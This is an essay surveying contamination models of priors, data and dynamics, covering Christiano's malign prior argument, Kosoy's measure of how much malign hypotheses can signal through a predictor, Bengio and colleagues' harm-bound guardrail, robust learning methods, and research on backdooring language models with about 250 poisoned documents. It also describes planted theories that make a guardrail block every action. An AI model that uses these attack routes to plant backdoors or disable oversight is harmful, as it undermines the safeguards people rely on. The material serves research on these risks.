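A prior could contain malign hypotheses even if no one has tampered with it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses one such argument, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, about the universal distribution, a prior that covers every computable theory and favours simple ones. Some of those theories may describe worlds whose inhabitants want to influence whoever makes predictions with this prior. The essay's author came to take the argument more seriously but still has many reservations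 about whether it works.

Kosoy's aim is an algorithm that learns to predict well without letting μ use its outputs for an attack, for example by requiring a certain level of confidence before it acts. With Johannes Treutlein, she proposed a measure of how far an algorithm falls short of this, which she calls its malign capacity. The definition has four steps:

1. Fix the benign part β, the true environment and a number of time steps n.
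2. For each possible malign part, work out the probabilities of all the histories of actions and observations that could result from running the algorithm for n steps.
3. Treat the malign part as a sender who picks one of these distributions, or a mixture of them, to transmit a message, and the history as what the receiver sees. Find the largest amount of information that the sender could transmit in this way.
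4. Take the largest such amount over all the benign parts and environments under consideration.

If the malign part can't affect the history, all the distributions are the same and the capacity is zero. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, all of which would be fixed without the malign part. If the malign part can set every prediction, it can transmit 1,000 bits. If it can change at most one, there are 1,001 possible histories and the capacity is about 10 bits. With up to ten changes, the capacity is about 78 bits. Kosoy's goal is a capacity that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of n, as it does in the last two cases, together with a good limit on regret, which is the algorithm's shortfall compared with the best available behaviour. The proposal doesn't give an algorithm that achieves this.

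The capacity includes effects that a limit on the average weight λ would miss. An algorithm that stays silent whenever its hypotheses disagree would avoid false predictions, but malign hypotheses could time their disagreements to send a message through the silences. The capacity includes these silences because they are part of the history.

Information is only a rough guide to damage, however. A single bit is enough to switch the operator from holding to proceeding, so even a very low capacity can allow serious damage if that decision matters far more than the others. A malign part might also transmit many bits through choices that make no difference. The measure seems most useful when an attack would need a long message, such as detailed instructions.

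### A harm bound based on the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues treat the problem as one of decision-making. An AI system proposes an action, and a guardrail must estimate the probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail has a countable list of theories of the world, a prior over them, and a probability of harm under each theory. One of the theories is true, but which one is unknown.

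The theories are like a committee of experts, one of whom is right. The others may outvote that expert, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one. But some theory will nearly always predict disaster, so the guardrail should consider only theories that remain plausible given the data.

Ville's result shows which ones it can safely ignore. When the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior probability isn't expected to rise. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior P(i*), where i* stands for the true theory. Now write h(i) for the probability of harm under theory i and P(i|D) for its posterior given the data D. The true harm probability h(i*) equals P(i*|D)h(i*) divided by P(i*|D). Replacing the numerator by the largest such product over all theories, and the denominator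 by its lower limit, gives

h(i*) ≤ max P(i|D)h(i) / [δP(i*)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all times and all proposed actions at once, even if the observations aren't independent.

The bound is often too loose to use. With 100 equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.0005, which multiplies the largest product by 2,000. The guardrail could certify that an action has less than a 1 percent chance of harm only if every product were below five in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far above 1, where it is uninformative.

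The stronger version ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory i* stays on this shortlist at all times, so the highest harm estimate on the shortlist is at least the true one without being multiplied by 2,000.

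Now suppose the prior is a held prior to which somebody has added theories. The true theory's prior probability is at least (1 − ε) times its clean probability g(i*), so the first bound becomes

h(i*) ≤ max P(i|D)h(i) / [δ(1 − ε)g(i*)],

and the shortlist needs an α below δ(1 − ε)g(i*). Contamination therefore loosens the guarantee by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.01 for ε = 0.01 and only 2 when half of the prior is corrupt.

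The guarantee holds up well because a falsely low estimate of harm cannot lower a maximum. Suppose the planted copy of the true theory, which ended up with half of the posterior, falsely predicts that a certain action is harmless. Under the true theory, the action has a 1.5 percent chance of causing harm, and the guardrail's limit is 1 percent. A guardrail that averages over the posterior gets 0.75 percent and allows the action. One that takes the maximum over the shortlist gets at least 1.5 percent and rejects it, as long as the true theory is still on the list.

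### False alarms

Taking the maximum gives no such protection against false warnings. Suppose the planted copy assigns probability 1 to harm from every action, but its other predictions match the true theory's. No evidence then removes it from the shortlist, and the guardrail rejects every action. In the example with 100 theories, α has to be just under 0.0005. Once the evidence has eliminated the other theories, the copy needs only 0.05 percent of the remaining posterior to stay on the shortlist, so a starting share of about five millionths of the prior is enough.

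Raising α would exclude a copy that started with such a small prior, but the guarantee requires α to stay below δ(1 − ε)g(i*). The guardrail can't distinguish a planted theory from a true one when both have small priors and equally good records, so any rule guaranteed to keep the true theory must also keep the planted one.

The operator has the same problem without any guardrail. Suppose the clean probability of "unsafe" is 0.1 percent and the contaminating 1 percent of the prior is entirely on "unsafe". The operator then holds a probability of 1.1 percent, which gives proceeding an expected value of −1.10. Even an operator who knows ε can conclude only that the clean probability is between 0.1 and 1.11 percent, and the decision changes within that range, at 0.99 percent. Under the worst-case rule, contamination that lowers the probability of "unsafe" has little effect, but contamination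 that raises it can stop the operator from proceeding.

How serious a false alarm is depends on how much harm inaction does. If the agent can always hand the decision to someone else, a false alarm is a nuisance. But an adversary may be satisfied with disabling the agent, and people who see the guardrail repeatedly block harmless actions may turn it off.

Guardrails of this kind can be too cautious even when the prior is uncorrupted. Bengio and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features raised the average reward. The agent began with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updated them after each pull, for up to 25 pulls. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous.

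In 10,000 games, the shortlist guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. Since the true list had a prior probability of 1/1,024, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

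Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the agent treats those demonstrations as evidence, a theory in which every action is harmful would lose weight each time the mentor acted. A planted theory could avoid this if it classed as harmful only the actions the mentor is unlikely to demonstrate. It would still stop the agent from doing anything new.

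### If the true theory is missing

The factor 1/(1 − ε) applies only to corruption that adds theories. If the corruption can also delete theories, and the true theory's clean probability was at most ε, the held prior may give the true theory probability zero, in which case the harm bound fails. If the clean probability was 0.02 and the total variation limit is 0.01, the true theory keeps at least half of its probability, so the bound at most doubles.

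If a theory has been deleted from the agent's prior, more evidence can't bring it back. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair, but the agent gives probability one half to each of two wrong theories, such as that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each head favours the first theory and each tail favours the second by the same amount. The agent's posterior never settles, and the agent repeatedly becomes almost certain of one theory and then of the other.

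*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written with language models, makes a more general objection. It argues that nobody can check whether the true theory is on the list without checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. This is a fair point about systems that act in the open world, but the draft goes too far in claiming that nothing remains when the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy. However, a theory can be the closest on everything the agent has observed and still be wrong about harm.

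*Infra-Bayesianism* addresses the same gap with what it presents as a way to reason when no hypothesis in the prior is exactly true. A simpler precaution would be to reserve some prior probability for a theory that the agent can't state. The shortlist guardrail would then need a harm probability for this theory too. With the most cautious value, 1, the guardrail would reject every action for as long as the theory stayed on the shortlist.

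## Contamination models in machine learning and sequential decisions

The guardrail in the previous section had a contaminated prior. In a learning system, the same formula can also describe errors in the likelihood, the data it receives after training, or the dynamics (how its actions change its surroundings). The value of collecting more data depends on where the contamination is.

### Regression with a contaminated prior and likelihood

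The regression model of Caprio and colleagues passes an input through N randomly generated functions, called features, and uses a weighted sum of their outputs as its prediction. Training adjusts only the weights. If the weights have a normal prior and the noise is normal, the predictive distribution for a new input is also normal. Contaminating the prior by ε and the likelihood by η turns this single distribution into a set of distributions.

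The approach draws on a 2023 theorem by Caprio and colleagues, which extends Wasserman and Kadane's bound on the posterior probability of a set A to uncertain likelihoods. The bound keeps the form U/(U + V), but the largest U now uses each hypothesis's highest likelihood inside A, and the smallest V uses each hypothesis's lowest likelihood outside A. The bound is still exact for a contamination class.

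Suppose the physician also doubts the test, with η = 0.05. The chance of a positive result is then between 90.25 and 95.25 percent for an ill patient and between 9.5 and 14.5 percent for a healthy one. With ε = 0.1, the probability of disease after a positive result is between 5.4 and 55.1 percent, compared with 7.9 to 53.8 percent when the likelihood is known. Treating is still better under every combination, though only narrowly in the worst case.

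The theorem assumes bounded likelihoods. A yes-or-no test always satisfies this, but a continuous measurement may not, because the contamination can concentrate its whole share η at the observed value, where the density then has no upper limit. The posterior bounds would then be 0 and 1, much as in Owhadi and Scovel's brittleness results. The 2026 regression model therefore limits how high the contamination's density can spike.

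It also uses a more cautious update than the theorem. The lower posterior probability is the lower prior probability times the lowest likelihood, divided by the largest marginal likelihood that any prior allows, even if no single prior produces both extremes. For the physician with a known likelihood, this gives 0.00855/0.19265, or 4.4 percent, compared with Huber's exact bound of 7.9 percent. The 4.4 percent bound is below the treatment threshold, so this update would leave the physician unsure about treating.

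For the regression model, Caprio and colleagues prove that the lower predictive density is at most (1 − η) times the ordinary one, and that the upper density is at least (1 − η) times the ordinary one plus η times any density. They conclude that moderate contamination of the prior and likelihood has about the same effect as contaminating the prediction directly.

To get an interval with a lower probability of 1 − α, an analyst therefore takes the ordinary interval with probability (1 − α)/(1 − η). For a 90 percent interval and η = 0.05, this probability is 94.7 percent, so the interval extends 1.94 predictive standard deviations on either side instead of 1.64. If η is 0.1 or more, no finite interval has a lower probability of 90 percent.

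The adjusted interval may be too short, because (1 − η) times the ordinary density is only an upper bound on the lower density, which may be well below it. The interval's lower probability is therefore at most 90 percent. The formula also omits the prior's ε, which is reasonable only if ε times the highest likelihood is small compared with the marginal likelihood. In the normal example with 10,000 readings, the highest likelihood was 182 times the marginal likelihood, so with ε = 0.1 the omitted term would be about 20 times the term the formula keeps. That example had one unknown, while a random-feature model has many. An analyst with labelled validation data can at least check how often the interval contains the outcome.

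The experiments instead examined double descent. In these models, the prediction error often rises to a sharp peak when the number of features is close to the number of training examples, then falls again. Caprio and colleagues simulated data in which each training label had a probability η of being shifted by a large fixed amount, and fitted the model without any penalty on large weights. The contamination made the peak much higher than it was with clean labels but did not move it.

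Their variance bounds also peak there, since both are multiples of the ordinary variance. With η = 0.1, the lower variance is at most 0.90 times the ordinary variance and the upper is at least 1.17 times, if the contamination spreads evenly over three standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Over ten standard deviations, the 1.17 would become about 4.2, so the width of the band depends on the analyst's choice of range as well as on η. The simulations did not measure the coverage of the adjusted interval.

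### What learning removes

In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) compare how errors in the posterior and in the likelihood affect a decision-maker who has already updated. They perturb both, and limit each one's divergence from the original instead of mixing in an arbitrary distribution q. For small perturbations, the worst-case expected cost rises by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the standard deviation, across the posterior, of the expected cost given θ, and the other to the average standard deviation of the cost when θ is known.

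In their example, a seller sets a price p, and demand is normal with mean a + bp and standard deviation 3. Under the posterior, a has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.75, while b has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2.5. Without any allowance for error, the best price is $5, with an expected revenue of $12.50. By their formulas, a divergence of 0.01 in the posterior lowers expected revenue by about $8.90, and the same divergence in the likelihood lowers it by about $2.10.

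If learning cuts the posterior variance to a quarter, the first loss falls to about $4.40, and it falls to zero once a and b are known. The second loss stays at $2.10 however much the seller learns about a and b. Lowering the price to $4 costs only 50 cents of expected revenue and reduces the two losses to about $5.70 and $1.70.

The first loss can vanish only because Gotoh and colleagues' method, like Watson and Holmes's, can't give probability to values already excluded. It therefore can't change a posterior concentrated on one value. Arbitrary contamination of the posterior could still move a share ε of the probability to any other value. Contaminating the prior and then updating has a milder effect, because the data then reduce the weight of the contamination too.

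### Contaminated data after training

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) applies the contamination model to data. A system learns from examples drawn from a distribution P and then has to work with data from (1 − ε)P + εR, where R can be any distribution. The worst-case average loss is again (1 − ε) times the average loss under P plus ε times the largest possible loss.

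A shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs it 3 and each unit short costs it 8. If demand has no upper limit, the loss from any order is also unlimited, so the worst-case rule can't rank the possible orders.

The shop could assume a maximum demand, but a guessed maximum might exclude a good deal of real demand. Chen and colleagues instead learn a "bulk" region that contains most of P with a stated confidence:

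1. Fit a centre and spread to part of the training data, and define each point's score as its distance from the centre relative to the spread.
2. Compute the scores of m further points that played no part in the fitting.
3. Choose a cut-off high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − γ of P lies below it.

The third step relies on a standard inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the m points below a cut-off differs from the true share by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), for all cut-offs at once. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043, so to certify that the bulk holds 95 percent of P, the cut-off must lie above 99.3 percent of the held-out points. With fewer than about 740 points, certification at this level is impossible, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

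The system then minimises the same formula, but calculates the average and largest losses only over the bulk. Suppose the bulk of demand for one item runs from 0 to 100 units. An order of about 73 units minimises the largest loss, which is about 218 and occurs if demand is either 0 or 100. As ε rises, the best order moves from the one with the lowest average loss towards 73.

Contamination outside the bulk can still raise the expected loss after deployment. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is at most the formula's value, with ε increased to cover errors in the fitted distribution, plus a term for the tail. If the loss has a finite mean square, the tail term is the root-mean-square loss times the square root of the probability outside the bulk. With 5 percent of the deployment data outside, it adds 22 percent of the root-mean-square loss. The objective is finite, but the guarantee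 still depends on an assumption about extreme losses, because nobody can measure either quantity from the training data alone.

They also relate this class to total variation. The worst-case expected loss within total variation distance ε is (1 − ε) times the average of the worst 1 − ε fraction of losses, plus ε times the largest loss.

In the first experiment, the shop sold five items with heavy-tailed demand. Demand spikes replaced 0, 10 or 20 percent of the test data. With spikes, the bulk method gave a better trade-off between the average and variance of the cost than four rival robust methods. Without spikes, it was too cautious at large ε, but at its best ε it did about as well as the rivals. The bulk method took 1.3 seconds on average, against 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for three rivals and 23.5 for the fourth.

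In the second experiment, models learned to predict California house prices from the eastern half of the data and were tested on the westernmost fifth. The bulk method's average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for the best competing method and $127,000 for ordinary training. Over the worst 2 percent of predictions, the average errors were $239,000, $265,000 and $277,000, respectively.

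The third used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier has to label as toxic or harmless. The concern here was accuracy in the worst of 16 groups, defined by the label and the identity that the comment mentions. GroupDRO, an existing method, trains for the worst mixture of groups, and Chen and colleagues added contamination on top of it:

| Training objective | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
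|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Average of the largest losses | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| GroupDRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO, trained only on the bulk | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| GroupDRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Restricting the training data to the bulk made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to come from the contamination term. Even so, 51.6 percent is barely better than guessing between two labels. The classifiers were simple because the aim was to compare training objectives.

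In the last two experiments, the test data came from other places or other mixtures of groups, with no known fraction of arbitrary data. The results are evidence that the objective works well under such shifts, but they do not test its guarantee when exactly a fraction ε of the data is corrupt.

### Sets that widen where evidence is scarce

A contamination class with a fixed ε allows for the same amount of doubt about familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) let the doubt vary between inputs. Their sets represent doubt about the probabilities that a trained neural network should give to an input's possible labels, rather than contamination of a prior or the data.

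For each new input, the method finds training examples that the network represents similarly and counts their labels, giving closer examples more weight. It keeps every label distribution whose likelihood, given these weighted counts, is at least α times the highest. The set is wider when there are fewer similar examples. For instance, if one of two possible labels hasn't appeared in k equally weighted examples, its upper probability is 1 − α^(1/k). With α = 0.05, that is 45 percent after five examples and 6 percent after fifty.

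The decision rule tries to minimise the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst few percent of losses, under the worst distribution in the set. Minimising it under the estimated distribution alone can fail badly, because the average omits bad outcomes whose estimated probability is zero.

A simulated driving task shows this failure. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and causes a crash on about 27 percent of drives, but it has a higher expected reward than a long, safe detour. The agents had to plan from fixed records in which each hazardous cell appeared only k times. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. One that minimised expected shortfall using its best estimates took the short route whenever the records contained no crash. The agent with credal sets never crashed, whatever the value of k.

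An agent that always took the detour would have had the same crash record, so we can't tell from this task how often the credal agent would refuse a safe but rarely observed shortcut. But the sets do respond to unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues trained a network on one collection of images and used the width of the sets to pick out images from other collections. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.929 to 0.980 on four collections, and the best rival scored 0.912 to 0.972.

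### Contaminated dynamics

When a system makes a series of decisions, each action affects which situations it faces later. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The value V(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards from state s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

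V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′)].

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, contaminate the dynamics. Each transition distribution becomes (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution over states. The rewards stay as they were. The worst q always leads to the state with the lowest value, so the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′)] + γε min V.

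The worst q can be different for each state and action. This makes the set rectangular, so a plan made in advance agrees with one recomputed at every step.

The last term, γε min V, is the same number for every state and action. Call it c. Now let W be the value function of an ordinary problem with the same rewards and transitions but with discount γ(1 − ε). Adding a constant k to W gives

max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ p(s′|s,a)(W(s′) + k)] + c = W(s) + γ(1 − ε)k + c.

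If k = γ(1 − ε)k + c, the right side is W(s) + k, so V = W + k solves the robust equation. Adding the same constant to every state's value doesn't change which action is best, so the optimal robust policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary problem with discount γ(1 − ε).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the new discount is 0.9405. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), falls from 100 steps to about 17. A reward of 100 that takes 50 steps to reach is worth 60.5 under the original discount and 4.7 under the new one, so the robust agent would prefer an immediate reward of 10.

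The effect is so strong because the contamination applies again at every step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one contaminated transition is 99.4 percent. If the agent instead had a single 5 percent doubt about its model of the world, it would have a contaminated prior over models and would give the worst case a weight of 5 percent only once.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the equivalence and presents it as a sign that the model has limited applicability. The resulting caution does seem odd, because an agent beside a cliff is no more exposed to the contamination than one in an open field. Under q, either can end up over the edge. The robust agent therefore has no extra reason to avoid the cliff, and since it discounts the future more heavily, it may take a shorter path along the edge.

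The equivalence fails if contamination can't lead to every state. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows it to lead only to neighbouring states. The penalty then depends on the worst state nearby, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the cliff. The equivalence generally fails for total variation too. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the worst case then moves probability from an action's best outcomes to the worst state, so the penalty depends on how good those outcomes were. The total variation set contains Wang and Zou's set, so its worst case must be at least as bad, although they call it less conservative.

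The contamination model's main attraction is that it is easy to learn with. Wang and Zou adapted Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of each action in each state and improves it after every step. In terms of rewards, the robust version moves Q(s,a) a small way towards

r + γ(1 − ε) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + γε min V,

where s′ is the state that actually followed and min V is the lowest current estimate of any state's value. The agent needs neither a model of the transitions nor an adversary to train against. Wang and Zou proved that the estimates converge to the robust values about as fast as ordinary Q-learning converges, up to a constant factor. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on this algorithm.

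In Wang and Zou's experiments, robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning when both had trained on an inaccurate version of the environment. But the equivalence implies that ordinary Q-learning with the smaller discount factor would converge to the same policy. Comparing the two algorithms at the same discount factor therefore can't separate the benefit of the robust algorithm from that of a shorter horizon.

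*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a failure state with a value of zero, the lowest any state can have. The constant k is then zero, so the robust values, as well as the policy, match those of the ordinary problem with the shorter discount. The paper advises keeping the original discount when setting safety limits and testing the policy in altered environments, because the shorter one is only used to find a robust policy.

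Corrupt dynamics and corrupt records of the dynamics are different problems, and other data can be corrupt when neither is present. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers corruption in people's judgements of which behaviour is better, but not in the observed transitions. The agent's uncertainty about each transition therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times it has tried that action in that state. In Wang and Zou's model, by contrast, ε stays the same however many transitions the agent observes.

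## Choosing the contaminating fraction

With a base prior of 0.999 on "safe", the operator proceeds if ε is 0.005 and holds if it is 0.01, so the decision depends on ε, which is an input to the formulas. Berger and Berliner treat ε as the amount of error possible in π0, while Caprio and colleagues treat it as the analyst's tolerance for such error. Evidence can bear on how much error is possible, but no evidence could show a tolerance to be mistaken, because it is a degree of caution.

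### Asking an expert

Few experts could say what share of their prior might be wrong. They may find it easier to name the highest and lowest probabilities they would consider reasonable for some event A. If the highest is U, solving U = (1 − ε)π0(A) + ε gives

ε = (U − π0(A)) / (1 − π0(A)).

If the lowest is L, solving L = (1 − ε)π0(A) gives ε = 1 − L/π0(A).

Suppose the physician puts the probability of disease at 1 percent but would accept anything from 0.5 to 5 percent. Matching the upper limit requires an ε of 0.04, but the class then goes no lower than 0.96 percent. Matching the lower limit requires an ε of 0.5, and the class then goes as high as 50.5 percent. No single ε reproduces the physician's range, which suggests that this kind of doubt doesn't have the form of a contamination.

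Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, objected more generally that replacing a probability with an interval means choosing two numbers precisely instead of one, so the method still depends on an arbitrary choice. Being vague about ε doesn't avoid this. If q is unrestricted, an analyst who will say only that ε is at most 0.5 ends up with the class for ε = 0.5, because it contains the classes for all smaller values of ε. An analyst who gives probability 0.9 to ε = 0 and 0.1 to ε = 0.5 can average the priors, but the result is 0.95π0 + 0.05q, an ordinary contaminated prior with ε = 0.05.

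### Learning from a record

A track record can help if the same source has produced many priors. Suppose an expert has given 90 percent intervals for 50 quantities that somebody later measured, and 40 of the intervals contained the true value. If the expert's base priors are well calibrated and the intervals cover a fraction c of the values that come from the contamination, then

0.8 = 0.9(1 − ε) + εc.

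Since c can't be negative, ε is at least 0.11. The record gives no upper limit, because a larger c allows a larger ε. If c were 0.7, for example, ε would be 0.5. The lower limit is uncertain too, because with only 50 cases the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent, and 90 percent would be consistent with ε = 0. The record also provides little evidence about an adversary who corrupts only the next prior.

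Data from the current problem are even less useful for setting the prior's ε. A thousand readings of θ give a thousand draws from the likelihood but only one from the prior, because they all share the same θ. Choosing the ε that fits best doesn't work either. A q that puts all its mass on the best-fitting hypothesis always gives the data at least as high a marginal likelihood as π0 does, so the best fit over both q and ε is at ε = 1.

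Contaminated data are different because the fraction η applies to every observation. Caprio and colleagues suggest taking the smallest η at which the adjusted interval reaches the desired coverage on held-out data. For example, if the ordinary 90 percent interval covers only 86 percent of the held-out outcomes, and extending it from 1.64 to 1.94 standard deviations raises coverage to 90 percent, η is 0.05. This η would also reflect any shortfall caused by a bad prior. They leave automatic selection of ε to future work and recommend showing how the conclusions change over a grid of values.

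### How much contamination would change the decision

For the physician, such a grid looks like this:

| ε | Probability of disease before the test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 to 2.0% | 8.7 to 16.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 to 5.95% | 8.4 to 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 10.9% | 7.9 to 53.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 to 30.7% | 6.3 to 80.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 50.5% | 4.6 to 90.6% |

The physician can also work backwards from the decision, by finding how large ε can be before the best action is no longer the same under every prior. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 4.8 percent, so before the test, waiting is best until ε exceeds 0.038. After a positive result, treating is best until ε exceeds 0.476, and after a negative one, waiting is best until ε exceeds 0.468. The physician then only has to judge whether ε is above or below one number, which is easy when that number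 is nearly one half. The same judgment is hard for the operator, whose switching value is 0.0089, because hardly anyone could tell an ε of 0.005 from one of 0.01.

*Robust Bayes Acts under Prior Perturbations* (Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2026) develops two measures of this kind for problems with finitely many acts and states. The lecture slides *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information* (Jansen and Rodemann, 2026) give the details. The slides use the set of all distributions that give each state a probability within ε of its prior probability. This set contains every contaminated prior with the same ε, and many other distributions.

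- The robustness radius of an act that is optimal under π0 is the largest ε at which it is still optimal under every distribution in the set.
- The contamination need of an act is the smallest ε at which it is optimal under at least one distribution in the set.

A single linear program finds an act's contamination need. It solves for the state probabilities and the smallest ε that satisfy these linear constraints: the probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, they must lie within ε of π0, and they must give the act at least as much expected utility as every other act.

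The robustness radius needs a search, because the act must win under all the distributions:

1. Pick a trial ε halfway between 0 and 1.
2. For each rival act, use a linear program to find the distribution in the set that is least favourable to the original act compared with that rival.
3. If the original act is at least as good as its rival in every case, the radius is at least the trial ε. Otherwise it is no larger than the trial ε.
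4. Halve the remaining interval and repeat.

This bisection works because a larger set can only make the worst case worse. Ten rounds locate the radius to within 0.001.

Jansen and Schollmeyer applied the measures to six investment portfolios. They grouped monthly returns from 2015 to 2024 into four economic regimes and took a portfolio's average return in each regime as its utility. They then compared the portfolios under eight priors, which ranged from fear of a recession to expectation of a boom. Three of the portfolios had these monthly returns, in percent:

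| Portfolio | Expansion | Recovery | Stagnation | Recession | Mean under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity core | 2.1 | 5.9 | −1.1 | −4.9 | 0.50 |
| Multi-asset | 1.5 | 5.1 | −1.1 | −2.9 | 0.65 |
| Equal-weight | 1.5 | 4.1 | −0.9 | −2.4 | 0.58 |

If all four regimes are equally likely, the multi-asset portfolio is the best of the six, but its robustness radius with these returns is only 0.044. Raising the probabilities of expansion and recovery from 25 to 29.4 percent each, and lowering those of the other two regimes, makes the equity portfolio as good as the multi-asset one. The opposite change makes the equal-weight portfolio as good. Both therefore have a contamination need of 0.044, compared with 0.21 for a portfolio of mostly bonds.

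These figures are not contaminating fractions. If the prior can change only by mixing in a contamination, the multi-asset portfolio stays best until ε reaches 0.13, when a contamination that puts all its probability on recession makes the equal-weight portfolio equally good. An analyst who elicited an ε of 0.1 and compared it with the radius of 0.044 would wrongly conclude that the choice was in doubt.

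Jansen and Schollmeyer also combine the two measures with the cost of selecting each act. An optimal act's score is its radius divided by the largest radius of any act, and any other act's score is the negative of its contamination need divided by the largest need. They then subtract a cost term with weight λ. As λ grows, the selection moves from stable portfolios to cheap ones, and only four of the six are ever selected. Without the cost term, the criterion always picks an act that was already optimal. If only one act was already optimal, it scores 1 however small its radius is, so the radius itself better indicates how fragile the choice is.

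### Checks for conflict between prior and data

Many papers test for conflict between the data and the base prior with a check that Evans and Moshonov proposed in 2006. The check is the probability, under the base prior, of data at least as improbable as the data observed. It is computed from a summary of the data that keeps only the information about θ, such as the average of the readings. Al-Labadi and Evans advise checking the model of the data first and the prior only if the model passes.

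*On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) gives the formula for a normal mean. In the normal example, with n readings that average x̄, it is

2[1 − Φ(|x̄| / √(2 + 1/n))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single measurement of 3 gives 0.08. If the average stays at 3 as readings accumulate, the value falls only to 0.034, which is the base prior's probability that θ is at least 3 away from zero. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) describes the general result behind this. With enough data, the check converges to the prior probability of values no more probable than the true one. More data can't make it more decisive than that, because there is only one true value to compare with the prior.

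A small value in a check for prior-data conflict doesn't show what ε should be. Analysts usually respond by replacing the prior with a weaker one. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) does this for the proportions of several categories, and notes that a uniform prior over the proportions always gets a value of 1. So passing the check is not evidence that a prior is well founded.

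*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes prior-data conflict checks as assessing whether the prior puts all its mass in the tails of the likelihood. A contaminated prior can easily pass such a check if nine tenths of its mass is in the right place. Contamination can also hide a conflict. If a tenth of the held prior is a spike at 3, the check's value for a measurement of 3 rises from 0.08 to 0.17, because the spike makes that measurement more probable.

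The check has no power against a contamination that copies the clean prior's predictions and adds a false claim about something unmeasured, because every possible data set has the same marginal likelihood with or without the contamination. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) uses a different statistic, the distance from prior to posterior, but the data don't change the odds on the false claim, so this check can't detect it either. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, an econometrics paper, studies perturbations that preserve the marginal likelihood, since otherwise the worst prior might be one that fits the data very badly. For contaminations of this kind, ε has to be chosen using something other than the data.

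### Poisoned documents and corrupt beliefs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of corrupted training documents is a poor guide to the damage they do, although it may look like a direct measure of ε when training is the source of the corruption. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text. The poisoned documents taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

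Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the effect hardly changed while the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. In later fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text weakened a second backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

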